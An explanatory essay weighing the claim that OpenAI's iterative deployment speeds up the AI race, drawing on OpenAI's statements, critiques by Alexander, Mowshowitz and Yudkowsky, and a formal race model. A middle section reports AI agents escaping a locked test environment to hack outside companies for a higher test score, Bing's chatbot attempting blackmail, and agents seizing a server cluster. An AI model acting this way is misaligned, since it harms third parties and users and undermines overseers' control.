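# The charge that OpenAI's iterative deployment speeds up the race among AI labs

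## What OpenAI claims for releasing AI step by step

Iterative deployment is OpenAI's policy of releasing successively more capable AI systems and using what it learns from each to make the next one safer. OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, presents the policy as a safety measure. Its critics include Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten; Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone. Between them, they argue that each release draws money and rivals into the field, brings dangerous systems closer and leaves less time for safety work. Some also say that OpenAI decided to sell its models before it came up with the safety argument.

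OpenAI's goal is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it means AI systems generally smarter than humans. Much of the relevant safety work concerns alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. A race, in this dispute, is competition in which each lab moves faster or takes fewer precautions because it fears another will get ahead.

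Iterative deployment differs from staged release, in which a lab releases a single model in steps, first to a few users or in a weaker version, and checks the effects before going further. A lab could stage every release carefully and still bring out a stronger model every few months, so someone may approve of the staging but object to the pace.

People tend to conflate three questions: whether releases speed up the race, whether what people learn from them justifies that, and why OpenAI releases AI step by step. Answering one doesn't settle the others. People might learn enough from releases to justify speeding up the race, and a policy that a company adopts to make money might also be good for safety.

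### The releases in dispute

Most of the argument refers back to four releases:

- 2019: GPT-2, a text generator. OpenAI withheld the full model for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale, and released only a smaller version at first.
- 30 November 2022: ChatGPT, running on a model called GPT-3.5.
- February 2023: a chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and investor, built it on an OpenAI model.
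- March 2023: GPT-4, a much stronger model than the one behind the first ChatGPT.

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026, Brockman said that GPT-4 had finished training around August 2022 and that OpenAI held it back for about six months. He saw ChatGPT as a way to "get the infrastructure out first", so that the company would have tested its servers on real traffic before the better model arrived. OpenAI had been paying some 200 people to try the chatbot, and he did not expect it to become as popular as it did. This is one executive's recollection, nearly four years later, and it does not rule out other aims. But the learning he had in mind for that launch was about running a service under heavy traffic, which is much narrower than the learning in OpenAI's published argument.

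### The argument of February 2023

On 24 February 2023, with Bing's chatbot a few weeks old and GPT-4 still to come, OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*. Its case for releasing models comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one.
2. People and institutions adapt to AI by using real systems.
3. Use reveals problems that theory misses.
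4. So OpenAI should release weaker systems along the way.

OpenAI prefers a gradual transition (premise 1) because it expects powerful AI to make the whole world change much faster, and thinks people can adjust to this better in increments. It also thinks that a slower "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, is easier to make safe. In the same document, though, OpenAI says it expects the final stages to go quickly even if the transition starts slowly. Early releases can smooth the first part of the transition, but it is less clear whether they help with the last part, where OpenAI itself places the most extreme risks.

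Premise 2 is that early releases give people outside the lab time to adjust. OpenAI argued that if people meet AI while it is still fairly weak, they can experience its benefits and drawbacks for themselves, lawmakers can put regulation in place, the economy can adapt, and society can work out what it wants "while the stakes are relatively low". This works only if people use that time, and although a release gives lawmakers something concrete to consider, it can't make them act.

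The third premise starts from OpenAI's claim that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which makes it hard to plan in a vacuum. OpenAI therefore wanted a tight loop of release, learning and correction. This loop was meant to limit "one shot to get it right" scenarios, in which the first serious failure is beyond repair. By deploying less powerful versions first, OpenAI hoped to turn as much of the problem as possible into the ordinary kind, where engineers make mistakes and fix them.

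OpenAI also wrote that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. That is a reason to build such models, or at least to have access to them, but a weaker reason to release them, since a lab can study a model it has not released. Release adds the variety of real use, with millions of people trying things that no test team would think of.

OpenAI's conclusion also depends on an assumption it did not spell out, that releasing weaker systems barely changes when dangerous ones arrive. If so, early releases give society practice with little downside, but if each release brings that date forward, society also loses some of its time to prepare. Defenders of releasing can answer that holding back is also dangerous, because unused computing power would accumulate and allow a sudden jump in capabilities later (the "compute overhang" argument).

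In the same document, OpenAI acknowledged that deployment could have downsides, including "accelerating an unsafe race", empowering malicious actors, and causing social and economic disruption. It wrote that the balance between the upsides and downsides could shift at some point, in which case it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment.

OpenAI and its critics agree that a release can speed up a race. They disagree about how much, and about whether the harm already outweighs the benefit. The passage doesn't settle this, because OpenAI didn't say what sign of racing would count, how strong it would have to be, or who would judge. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the condition has been met, and OpenAI can keep its promise in good faith for years without ever finding that it applies.

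The document did describe some safeguards against racing. OpenAI pointed to a clause in its Charter, a published statement of its principles, that called for assisting other organizations instead of racing them late in the development of AGI. It had capped its shareholders' returns and put a nonprofit in control. It also favoured independent audits before release and thought the most advanced labs might at some point have to agree to limit how fast they increase their computing power. Whether OpenAI kept these commitments is more relevant to its sincerity than to the soundness of the four steps.

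### The claim that progress is continuous

Two years later, in March 2025, OpenAI based the argument on a new view of AGI. It wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to picture AGI as a single moment when systems that solve toy problems would turn into systems that change the world. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

If AGI arrives in a jump, earlier systems won't resemble it, so a lab can only rehearse by treating today's weak systems as if they were dangerous. OpenAI said this was why it had held back GPT-2. According to The Decoder, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputes that account. If progress is continuous, the next system will be much like the current one, and the way to make it safe is to learn from the current one in use. On this view, OpenAI wrote, "deployment aids rather than opposes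 safety".

Continuity strengthens premise 3 at its weakest point. In 2023 OpenAI had argued that use reveals problems, but finding a problem in one model helps with the next only if the two are similar enough, and continuity makes them similar. OpenAI qualified this argument, calling insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future systems and new training methods.

Assuming that progress is continuous doesn't supply the missing assumption about dates. Progress can be both continuous and very fast, so a critic can think that releases speed it up without expecting any sudden jump. OpenAI called ChatGPT's release a Rorschach test, in which people who expected discontinuous progress saw a setback and people who expected continuous progress saw a learning opportunity. That leaves out people who saw a setback because of what they expected Google and others to do next.

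The 2025 statement is more specific than the earlier one about what OpenAI might do if a model's risks became unacceptable. It might test the model in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed instead of the model itself. The following month, however, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its rules for testing models for severe dangers. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing even a model it judged a "critical risk" if a rival lab had already released a similar one. This made a rival's release a possible reason to go ahead, although in 2023 the danger of a race had been a possible reason to hold back.

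### The policy in 2026

OpenAI's current wording comes from *Our principles*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), published on 26 April. Altman called iterative deployment one of the most important things the company had figured out. As he described it, society has to face each new level of AI ability as it arrives, make sense of it, absorb it and work out together how to go on. This is mostly premise 2. He added that OpenAI does not mean this as its "only safety strategy", since it must also make its systems safe and do good technical work on alignment. He also expected periods in which OpenAI would have to work with governments and other labs to solve serious problems before going further.

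OpenAI has also used the term "iterative deployment" more broadly. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, a post of 20 July 2026, credits iterative deployment with exposing faults that OpenAI's tests had missed, but the deployment it describes was limited, monitored use of a model inside the company. By the definitions above, this is closer to staged release. Limited internal use can support the claim that use reveals what tests miss, but because it doesn't put a new product in front of rivals and investors, it can't show that the benefits of the public launches outweighed their harms.

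Altman made the broader case in an August 2026 podcast with David Senra. According to Huxiu's *奥特曼最新采访* (2026), a Chinese summary, he said that putting each generation of models before a vast number of users lets OpenAI see where alignment and safety systems fail and where users need looser restrictions. He argued that nobody can solve the problem by cutting off contact with reality. He also pointed out that OpenAI had built something most people in 2015 would have considered close to AGI, that the world had not ended, and that people ought to revise their forecasts. This is a fair point against anyone who predicted disaster by now. It counts for less against those who fear systems smarter than people, and Altman granted in the same interview that the work gets harder from here. According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*, he said that the smartest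 people are about as smart as the smartest models, and that the models are about to overtake them.

The largest change since 2023 is that OpenAI now speaks openly about slowing down. In June, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, backed an international body that could coordinate a slowdown in frontier development when needed (*Built for broad benefit*, 2026). They conceded that the incentives of commercial and national competition "are hard to escape". In August the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had temporarily slowed the scaling of its models for reasons of security and alignment. It did not present the slowdown as a response to racing, so this was not the change of plan it had promised in 2023.

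On 30 November 2026, four years after ChatGPT's release, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they argued shared rules would keep cautious labs from falling behind, and mentioned a September pause that OpenAI had made "at a real competitive cost". They left open where the first limit should sit, who would check, and what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. OpenAI also described competition more favorably than it had in 2023. In the opening of *People must remain in control of the future*, it credited commercial rivalry with driving progress, offering people more options and keeping power from gathering in too few hands.

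OpenAI now has working thresholds. In September it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards. But that threshold measures what a model can do, as would the limits proposed in November, and neither covers the harm OpenAI named in 2023, which was a release's effect on the pace of other labs.

### Where the critics attack the argument

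Hardly anyone in this dispute prefers a sudden transition to a gradual one, so premise 1 mostly stands. Alexander objects to the conclusion. One can accept that weaker systems teach useful things and still deny that OpenAI should release them, if each release uses up time that safety researchers need. Critics of the race also object to the conclusion, but they argue that a release changes what rival labs do, so OpenAI sets the pace for others as well as for itself. Their main example is ChatGPT.

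Yudkowsky disputes premise 3. He argues that if the first failure of a sufficiently capable system is irreparable, experience with systems too weak to cause such a failure may not teach what matters most. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* raises a related doubt about the continuity claim. Some critics call the safety argument a post-hoc justification, meaning that OpenAI found it after deciding on other grounds. They can accept all the premises because they dispute OpenAI's account of its own motives, and they could be right about those motives even if the policy is good.

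Premise 2 remains, and Altman himself has supplied some evidence on it. He told Senra that he had expected GPT-4 to upend the software business quickly in 2023, but it had not, because the economy has so much inertia. He was glad, since this makes the transition smoother. But if people and institutions adapt that slowly even when they have the systems, then the time between one level of capability and the next matters a great deal, and critics say OpenAI's releases are shortening it.

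## Scott Alexander's argument that releases use up the time for safety work

In March 2023 Alexander reviewed OpenAI's statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* in a post on Astral Codex Ten, *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. He thought the statement was very good, but he complained that the company promised to be careful later while planning to change nothing now. He explained this complaint with a story about an oil company.

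### The ExxonMobil comparison

Suppose ExxonMobil publishes a statement on climate change. It has consulted the leading environmentalists, makes firm commitments, and promises to do everything they ask once climate change becomes a real threat. An environmentalist might feel grateful at first, then wonder whether climate change becomes a threat at any single moment, whether that moment is still ahead, and what the company plans to do until then. Even an honest company might keep waiting for a final proof that never comes, because it can go on selling oil in the meantime.

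Alexander granted that the promise is more believable from an AI company than from an oil company, because AI may do little harm until it reaches some level of ability, whereas each half-degree of warming does more harm than the last. GPT-3 hadn't hurt anyone, he wrote, and GPT-4 probably wouldn't. One reader argued in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that OpenAI has a clear reason to change course that ExxonMobil lacks, since an oil company's ordinary business is harmful today while OpenAI's only becomes dangerous later. But the reader acknowledged that present AI research still uses up time, which is Alexander's main argument.

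### Burning timeline

Alexander says a lab is "burning timeline" when it shortens the time left before AI becomes dangerous. A harmless chatbot can do this if building it speeds up AI progress in general. In 2022, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools many people's predictions, expected human-like AI in 2040 and superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, around 2043. By the time Alexander wrote, they had moved superintelligence to 2031, which left alignment researchers eight years instead of twenty. In his oil analogy, environmentalists are on course to have solar power ready by 2045, but then ExxonMobil invents a super-oil that will put every major city under water by 2031.

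Alexander himself suspected that the forecasters had revised their dates too far. The twelve years are also an unreliable measure of the damage, because forecasters can change a date either because events have sped up or because they have learned that AI was already further along than they thought. If they mainly learned the latter from ChatGPT, some of those twenty years never existed and OpenAI can't have used them up. Another of Alexander's readers doubted that OpenAI had accelerated anything by more than 12 months.

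The 2031 date is now history. In early 2026 some 1,800 forecasters on Metaculus expected the first general AI system in August 2032, but that question is about AGI, so their answer doesn't update the date for superintelligence. Other forecasters are much further apart, as Lee (2026) shows in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of predictions:

- The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts AGI in 2027 and doesn't define it.
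- Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives 2028 for an automated coder, meaning AI that can take over the coding at an AI lab.
- The median answer from LEAP, a panel of experts and forecasters with strong records, is 2050. LEAP asks about AI that beats top-tenth professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times what a person costs.

Alexander's argument doesn't depend on which of these dates is right, since it concerns how much labs' actions bring the date forward. But losing a year matters far more if two years remain than if twenty-four do.

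### Gradual change would mean waiting between releases

Alexander also argued that OpenAI's own reasoning did not support its schedule. A lab that wanted a gradual transition would release one AI, wait until society had fully adapted to it and alignment researchers had learned everything they could, and then release the next. But ChatGPT, Bing's chatbot and GPT-4 were arriving within months of one another, and he wrote that nobody thought society had even partly adapted to any of them. OpenAI was gradual only in that it didn't do years of research in secret and then release the results all at once, and many schedules were possible between that and full speed.

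A reader replied that society never fully adapts to anything, and gave sugar, cars and social media as examples. The objection to the wording is fair, because Alexander's rule, taken literally, would forbid a second release forever. Under a looser rule, a lab could write down before each release what it hopes to learn from it, and hold back the next model until it has found out. OpenAI's loop of release, learning and correction seems to need something like this, since correction takes time.

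The gaps between releases have become very short. In July 2026 Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that at the current pace new models would significantly raise the stakes of misuse and misalignment "every couple of weeks", and he worried that work to reduce the risks might not keep up. Mowshowitz quotes him in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

### Keeping a lead to spend later

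Since the published argument didn't justify full speed, Alexander tried to work out what OpenAI might actually be thinking. He hadn't asked the company, so his three arguments are guesses based on debates he had heard. In each, a lab uses up time now to have more time, or more useful time, later.

One argument is that a careful lab should go at full speed until just before dangerous AI arrives, and slow down then. Researchers learn more about dangerous AI from strong systems than from weak ones. In the 1970s they could have learned nothing useful about alignment from industrial robot arms. In 2023 they could study how to stop a language model from saying bad words, but not how to stop an AGI from inventing superweapons. If a careful lab is two years ahead of its careless rivals, it can slow down for two years at some point without falling behind them. Researchers would learn more if it used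 those years just before dangerous AI arrives, when they could study the models that matter most, than if it used them now, when models are weak.

Alexander doubted that any lab could keep a lead for that long. DeepMind, now Google's AI lab, had thought it was establishing one, but OpenAI caught up. Within months of OpenAI's GPT models, Google, Facebook and Anthropic, which makes Claude, had comparable models. Within months of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, little-known startups had released Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. In his view the research had "moved everyone forward together".

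Later events have mostly borne him out. By about September 2026 the newsletter Obsolete, which campaigns against the race to build AGI, described OpenAI as having fallen behind Anthropic, and a lab that is behind has no lead to use for safety work. Citing The Information, Obsolete also reported that OpenAI had made its Astra model more capable but harder to understand, using a kind of training that AI companies had until then avoided as too dangerous. Obsolete said it was probably no accident that this happened after OpenAI lost its lead. This is a hostile writer's inference about motive, but if it's right, OpenAI responded to pressure late in the race by taking more risk, when the plan was to take less.

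A lab that keeps its lead must still choose to give it up to make time for safety work. Mowshowitz expects that people will rarely be willing to "burn the lead" completely.

### Leaving less compute overhang

Alexander next uses IQ as a rough stand-in for AI ability. He argues that people could probably deal with an AI of IQ 200 but perhaps not one of IQ 1000, so they should want as much time as possible between the two. AIs of IQ 200 would be dangerous enough to be worth studying, but most would still be on our side most of the time, so they might help with alignment research.

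How long this period lasts depends on where the next improvements come from. If researchers have already found most of the efficient methods, further progress needs more computing power, which grows slowly and visibly. A lab that has just spent $100 million on computers will take a while to raise $1 billion for the next set. If researchers have held back, easy improvements remain, and an AI of IQ 200 could find them and jump to IQ 1000 on existing machines without anyone noticing.

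OpenAI held a version of this view. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman wrote that many at the company thought the safest combination was a short time until AGI and a slow takeoff after it. One reason was that AGI would then arrive before so much spare computing power had built up. (He also thought a short timeline would make it easier for labs to coordinate.)

This argument depends on computing power growing slowly whatever the labs do, but OpenAI has since tried to make it grow much faster. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #179 Part 2*, the chipmaker Nvidia was in talks in the summer of 2026 to guarantee $250 billion for OpenAI's planned data center in southern Ohio, and the whole project could cost more than $500 billion, which is 500 times the larger sum in Alexander's example. A defender could answer that chips in constant use are not an overhang, which is partly right. But labs can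 apply a better method to the machines they already have, so the more machines there are, the further AI can advance before anyone has to build more. The argument's point about conspicuousness holds up better, since nobody could hide a project of this size.

Short timelines may still be safer for other reasons. But a lab that hurries to limit the overhang also has reason to want slower growth in computing power. OpenAI suggested in 2023 that the leading labs might one day have to agree to slow that growth.

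### Getting an early warning

Alexander also argues that a frightening incident might prompt people to act. Bing's chatbot had tried to blackmail users, but nobody was harmed and everyone laughed it off. He supposed that a stronger AI would at some point do something really scary, such as killing a few people with a drone. Everyone would then agree that AI is dangerous, more of the world's best scientists might turn to alignment, and the labs might agree to a truce. He thought it would be much better to get this warning five years before superintelligence than five months, and that going faster now might lengthen that gap.

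An incident of roughly this kind happened in 2026, though nobody died. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They included Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident".

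The labs did react to the breach. Altman said it had forced OpenAI to pause model training, and that AI development might have to be paced so that society had time to harden its defenses. About a week after the disclosure, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The breach was not the only cause of these reactions, since Anthropic had already called for a coordinated pause mechanism in June.

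Two House members introduced a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* two days after the disclosure. Mowshowitz supported the bill but noted that a lab could easily afford its maximum fine of about $20 million a day. In September, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and called it reckless that the company had continued testing after it detected the behavior, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. ABC News reported in *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) that OpenAI's spokesperson described the incident as a warning about the risks of increasingly capable AI, and that even narrow attempts to regulate technology had failed in Congress over the years.

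Some of the activity in Congress had other causes. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that, according to people close to the negotiations over a bipartisan Senate bill, its main motivation was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused AI companies of acting irresponsibly.

By 4 December there were three serious frontier AI bills, none of them law (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The strongest, the SAFE AI Act, would let a government body limit how fast companies' AI capabilities grow. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months later, in July 2028. Kokotajlo gives 2028 as the year for the automated coder.

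The warning led to much more than Bing's threats did, but not to the general agreement Alexander described. When Altman visited Congress about a week after the disclosure, reporters asked him little about the incident. Mowshowitz found this odd and doubts there will be a serious response until something catastrophic happens or people get hurt. Obsolete reports that after the hacks, a swarm of agents, including Astra, took control of an entire cluster of OpenAI's research servers.

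The incident is also weak evidence for public releases, because it happened while OpenAI was testing its models, not while customers were using them. A lab that built the same models but never sold them could have given the public the same warning. At most, the incident supports building strong systems and being open about what goes wrong.

### When burning time would be worth it

Alexander named three conditions for burning time now to be a good deal, and was skeptical of all of them:

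1. Burning time now has to buy time later. The lost leads counted against this.
2. A little time later has to be worth a lot of time now. The alignment researchers he had talked to said they already had their hands full with existing AIs, and would be happiest to understand those before the next generation came out. One told him that the arguments for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on. An AI safety researcher in the comments thought that even this was wrong, since nobody yet understood the insides of much older systems.
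3. Everyone has to play their part. The companies that are burning time now must become model citizens when the stakes rise, and use their lead for safety when they could be selling lucrative products. Governments must respond to a crisis responsibly.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a lab gives up four years of safety work now for a 50% chance of gaining one year later. The plan is worthwhile only if that chance is worth at least as much as the four early years, so one late year must be worth at least eight early ones.

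The answer depends heavily on how much time the lab uses up. If it uses up one year, as the reader who doubted any larger acceleration might say, a late year needs to be worth only two early ones. If it uses up all twelve years by which the Metaculus forecast moved, a late year needs to be worth 24. Alexander and OpenAI's defenders could agree on the value of late research and still disagree about the policy if they differ on how much time it uses up.

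Some evidence now suggests that late research is worth a lot. In July 2026 an OpenAI employee known as roon said that the best alignment researchers he knew were making ten times as much progress as two years before. He thought six months of research at the current level of AI would make for a "vastly safer world". Another commentator Mowshowitz quotes thought that a year's pause at GPT-2 wouldn't have changed anything, but that six extra months now might determine the outcome. These are impressions, and one comes from inside OpenAI, but a factor of ten would be enough in the example above.

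This supports OpenAI's view that late time is valuable, but it doesn't give researchers more of it. OpenAI took steps in that direction when it paused after the hacks and temporarily slowed down in August, but it is only one company. Roon was describing what he would do if he could coordinate a global slowdown, and no mechanism for doing that exists.

### If only one lab slows down

The best reply to Alexander, made by one of his readers in 2023, is that a cautious lab that slows down may only let others take the lead. The reader wrote that many groups were close to the cutting edge, that no one else would slow down if OpenAI did, and that US rules wouldn't bind other countries. If a race to AGI was going to happen anyway, the reader argued, at least one lab that cared about alignment should be in it.

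By 2026 many people at the labs were saying something similar. Axios called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, because joint restraint might make AI safer, but a lab or country that held back alone could lose out. US labs and policymakers also fear losing the lead to China, where developers of open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) are catching up.

Mowshowitz compares it instead to a stag hunt, a game in which everyone wins by cooperating but players who cooperate while others defect end up worst off. Each player would rather cooperate if the others will, so it might be enough for labs to be able to check on one another. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement would need enforcement because each player gains by defecting even when the others cooperate.

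This is a good reason for a lab not to stop on its own, but it doesn't show that releasing models makes anyone safer. A lab could try to keep up in research while releasing less often, although without products it would struggle to pay for it.

The clause in OpenAI's Charter about assisting other safety-conscious projects partly answered the dilemma. It gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. Alexander called the clause a great start, but asked who would judge the odds, define AGI and decide which projects qualified. He wanted OpenAI to set firmer triggers in advance so that nobody could change them later. This would be like ExxonMobil making a legally binding promise to change course the moment warming passed 1.5 degrees.

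How far this reply excuses OpenAI depends on what the other labs would have done without it. If they would have moved just as fast, OpenAI would have lost its lead by holding back, without gaining anyone much time. If its releases made them hurry, OpenAI helped create the pressure that its defenders now cite as the reason it can't slow down.

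## How one lab's release changes what the others do

In a 2025 statement, OpenAI treated the dispute over ChatGPT's release as one about whether AI progress is continuous. Mowshowitz replied that month that this overlooks most of what the release did. He thought OpenAI was tacitly assuming that a release matters only for its direct effects. But a release also changes what investors, rivals and OpenAI itself do next, whether progress is smooth or comes in jumps.

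### The indirect effects

Mowshowitz names six of them:

- **Spending and interest.** He calls ChatGPT a "starting gun" that set off a huge increase in the use of language models and in the money going into them.
- **Capital for OpenAI.** The launch brought OpenAI far more money and attention than it had before.
- **A change in the company.** ChatGPT helped turn OpenAI into a product company. A company with customers to keep loses more by a delay than a research lab does.
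- **Copying.** Rivals can learn from a released model by reverse engineering or distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one.
- **Beliefs about who is ahead.** People act on what they think the rankings are. Mowshowitz found it bizarre how much depended on exactly when the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its r1 model, relative to several others.
- **Habit.** If every lab gets used to releasing a model the moment it is ready, that affects everyone's decisions.

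DeepSeek's case shows how beliefs about which lab is ahead can affect release schedules. When its r1 model became a sensation in January 2025, Altman wrote on X that it was "legit invigorating to have a new competitor" and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". More recently, Musk, who runs the rival lab xAI, conceded that Anthropic was the front-runner and that he had been "clearly wrong" (Zimmermann, 2026, *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*). He said this because no company had released a model as good as Anthropic's, and he expected the next one soon.

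Despite all this, Mowshowitz agreed in 2025 with iterative deployment "at the current margins", provided the lab takes proper precautions. He had been harsher in March 2023, when he wrote in *AI #2* that OpenAI had greatly accelerated development and seemed to be in complete denial about it. The two judgments are compatible, because when several labs already sell similar chatbots, investors and rivals learn much less from one more release than they did from ChatGPT.

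He approves of iterative deployment only if a lab uses it partly to find out when to stop. He thinks people draw the wrong lesson from GPT-2. Nobody knew at the time what the model would do, even though OpenAI's fears about it look silly now, and releasing it gradually let OpenAI find out while it could still turn the model off. He therefore thinks a lab can move much faster with a closed model, which it can withdraw, than with an open one.

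The habit of releasing models makes it harder for a lab to stop. Mowshowitz warned in 2023 that a philosophy, habits and a business model built on deployment would be very difficult to stop when the time came. A lab that halts after a worrying result may also lose customers to labs that keep releasing.

### Yudkowsky's charge about the founding of OpenAI

Yudkowsky made his best-known accusation against OpenAI on Twitter in October 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote that the launch of OpenAI had "trashed humanity's chances of survival" so badly that nothing else Elon Musk had done could make up for it. He said that there had been "a nascent spirit of cooperation" before the launch, and that Musk destroyed it by making AI a contest over which monkey would get the poisoned banana. He also objected to the idea that everyone should have a powerful AI of their own.

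This charge concerns OpenAI's founding in December 2015 and its early ideal of openness, not the step-by-step release of stronger models. Yudkowsky still holds this view. Big Think quotes him telling the journalist Ezra Klein that he realized on the day OpenAI launched that humanity "probably wasn't going to survive this".

Alexander gave a fuller version on Astral Codex Ten in 2023. He wrote that in the early 2010s, people who worried about alignment wanted above all to avoid a race. DeepMind was the first big AI company, so the plan was to let it go slowly, get everything right and avoid hype. In his account, OpenAI's founding ended that plan, and after Musk left, the remaining team did all it could to challenge everyone else to a race.

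Musk now partly agrees with the charge. He told The Economist that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total grip on AI, but that founding it, and Anthropic's later split from it, had unintentionally sped up the race he hoped to slow (The News International, *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI*, 2026).

It is hard to tell how much cooperation among labs there was for OpenAI's founding to destroy. One dominant lab can be careful without cooperating with anyone, and that arrangement would have ended whenever a serious second lab appeared. Google and Facebook already had AI research groups of their own by 2015. Even if Yudkowsky is right, holding back ChatGPT seven years later would not have restored the situation before the founding. His charge supports the view that OpenAI has been bad for safety overall, but it is little help in judging any particular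 release.

### Why a smaller lead can mean less safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a simple mathematical model of a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI causes a disaster is one minus the winner's safety level.

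The teams also differ in how much they mind losing, which the paper calls enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team is as happy for a rival to build AI safely as to do so itself. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose enmity is 1, the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is 0.2 ahead. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the team behind could win by choosing one just under 0.3. It would do so because it places no value on losing and so prefers a 30% chance of a good outcome. The leader therefore has to cut its safety level to 0.2, where the other team can't overtake it even with a safety level of 0. The risk of disaster is then 0.8. With a lead of 0.6, the leader could have chosen a safety level of 0.6, and the risk would have been 0.4.

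This is the model's worst case. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can maintain twice the level of safety with the same lead. A lead of 0.6 then allows full safety, while a lead of 0.2 leaves a risk of 0.6. So the risk depends on both how close the labs are and how much they fear one another's success. Adding teams can also increase the risk.

In this model, a release could make things worse by helping rivals copy the leader or by attracting money that brings in new teams. It could also make things better if it earns the leader enough money to extend its lead.

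Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race in their model more dangerous. When two teams have an enmity of 1 and each is equally likely to have any capability from 0 to 1, the average risk is one half if neither team knows any capability, even its own. It rises to two thirds if both teams know both capabilities. If a team doesn't know where it stands, cutting safety a little only slightly raises its chance of winning, and it bears the extra risk whenever it wins. A team that knows it is just behind can be sure that a small cut will put it in front, and the leader must cut its own safety in response.

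A public release shows rivals what a lab is doing, and that knowledge makes a race more dangerous. But labs that want to slow down together need the same knowledge, so secrecy may prevent an agreement to end the race.

The model leaves out what OpenAI considers the main benefit of releasing. Its teams choose a safety level once and build one AI, so they can't learn from earlier systems how to make safety easier or more effective. In the example above, where the lead shrinks from 0.6 to 0.2, the lessons of a release would have to halve the risk just to cancel the effect of the smaller lead. The model provides no way to estimate whether real lessons would reduce risk that much. It covers how much care a lab can take but not when AI arrives, so it doesn't bear on Alexander's complaint about burning timeline.

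### What the rivals did after ChatGPT

Google's reaction is the clearest evidence that ChatGPT changed another lab's behavior. The New York Times reported in *A New Chat Bot Is a 'Code Red' for Google's Search Business* (2022) that managers had declared a "code red" within weeks of the launch, and that chief executive Sundar Pichai had redirected several teams to respond. In January 2023 the newspaper described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI. On 6 February Google announced its own chatbot, Bard.

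Google already had the technology when OpenAI released ChatGPT. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, pointed out that Google's PaLM had probably been the most powerful language model at some point, and Google had not released it as a product. So ChatGPT mainly made Google more willing to release its models, which is the effect that critics of racing describe.

Microsoft announced its Bing chatbot the day after Google announced Bard. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", meaning Google. That sounds like racing, and ChatGPT may have hastened the launch, but Microsoft was working on the chatbot before ChatGPT came out. Mowshowitz noted at the time that a prototype seemed to have been in testing in other markets for a year.

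In the same newsletter, Mowshowitz recorded what others did within about three months of ChatGPT's release. Mark Zuckerberg announced a team to build AI for WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. Snapchat announced a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology. Musk was recruiting researchers for a competitor because he thought ChatGPT was too "woke". OpenAI cut the price of ChatGPT's technology for outside developers by 90%, which made it harder for others to compete.

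Chinese companies caught what the newsletter ChinaTalk called "ChatGPT fever". One launched a chatbot called ChatYuan on 3 February, but it was soon suspended for breaking Chinese rules. Mowshowitz was pleased because he thought China was choosing censorship over AI development, which would keep the race from intensifying. Less than two years later, Altman brought releases forward in response to DeepSeek's r1.

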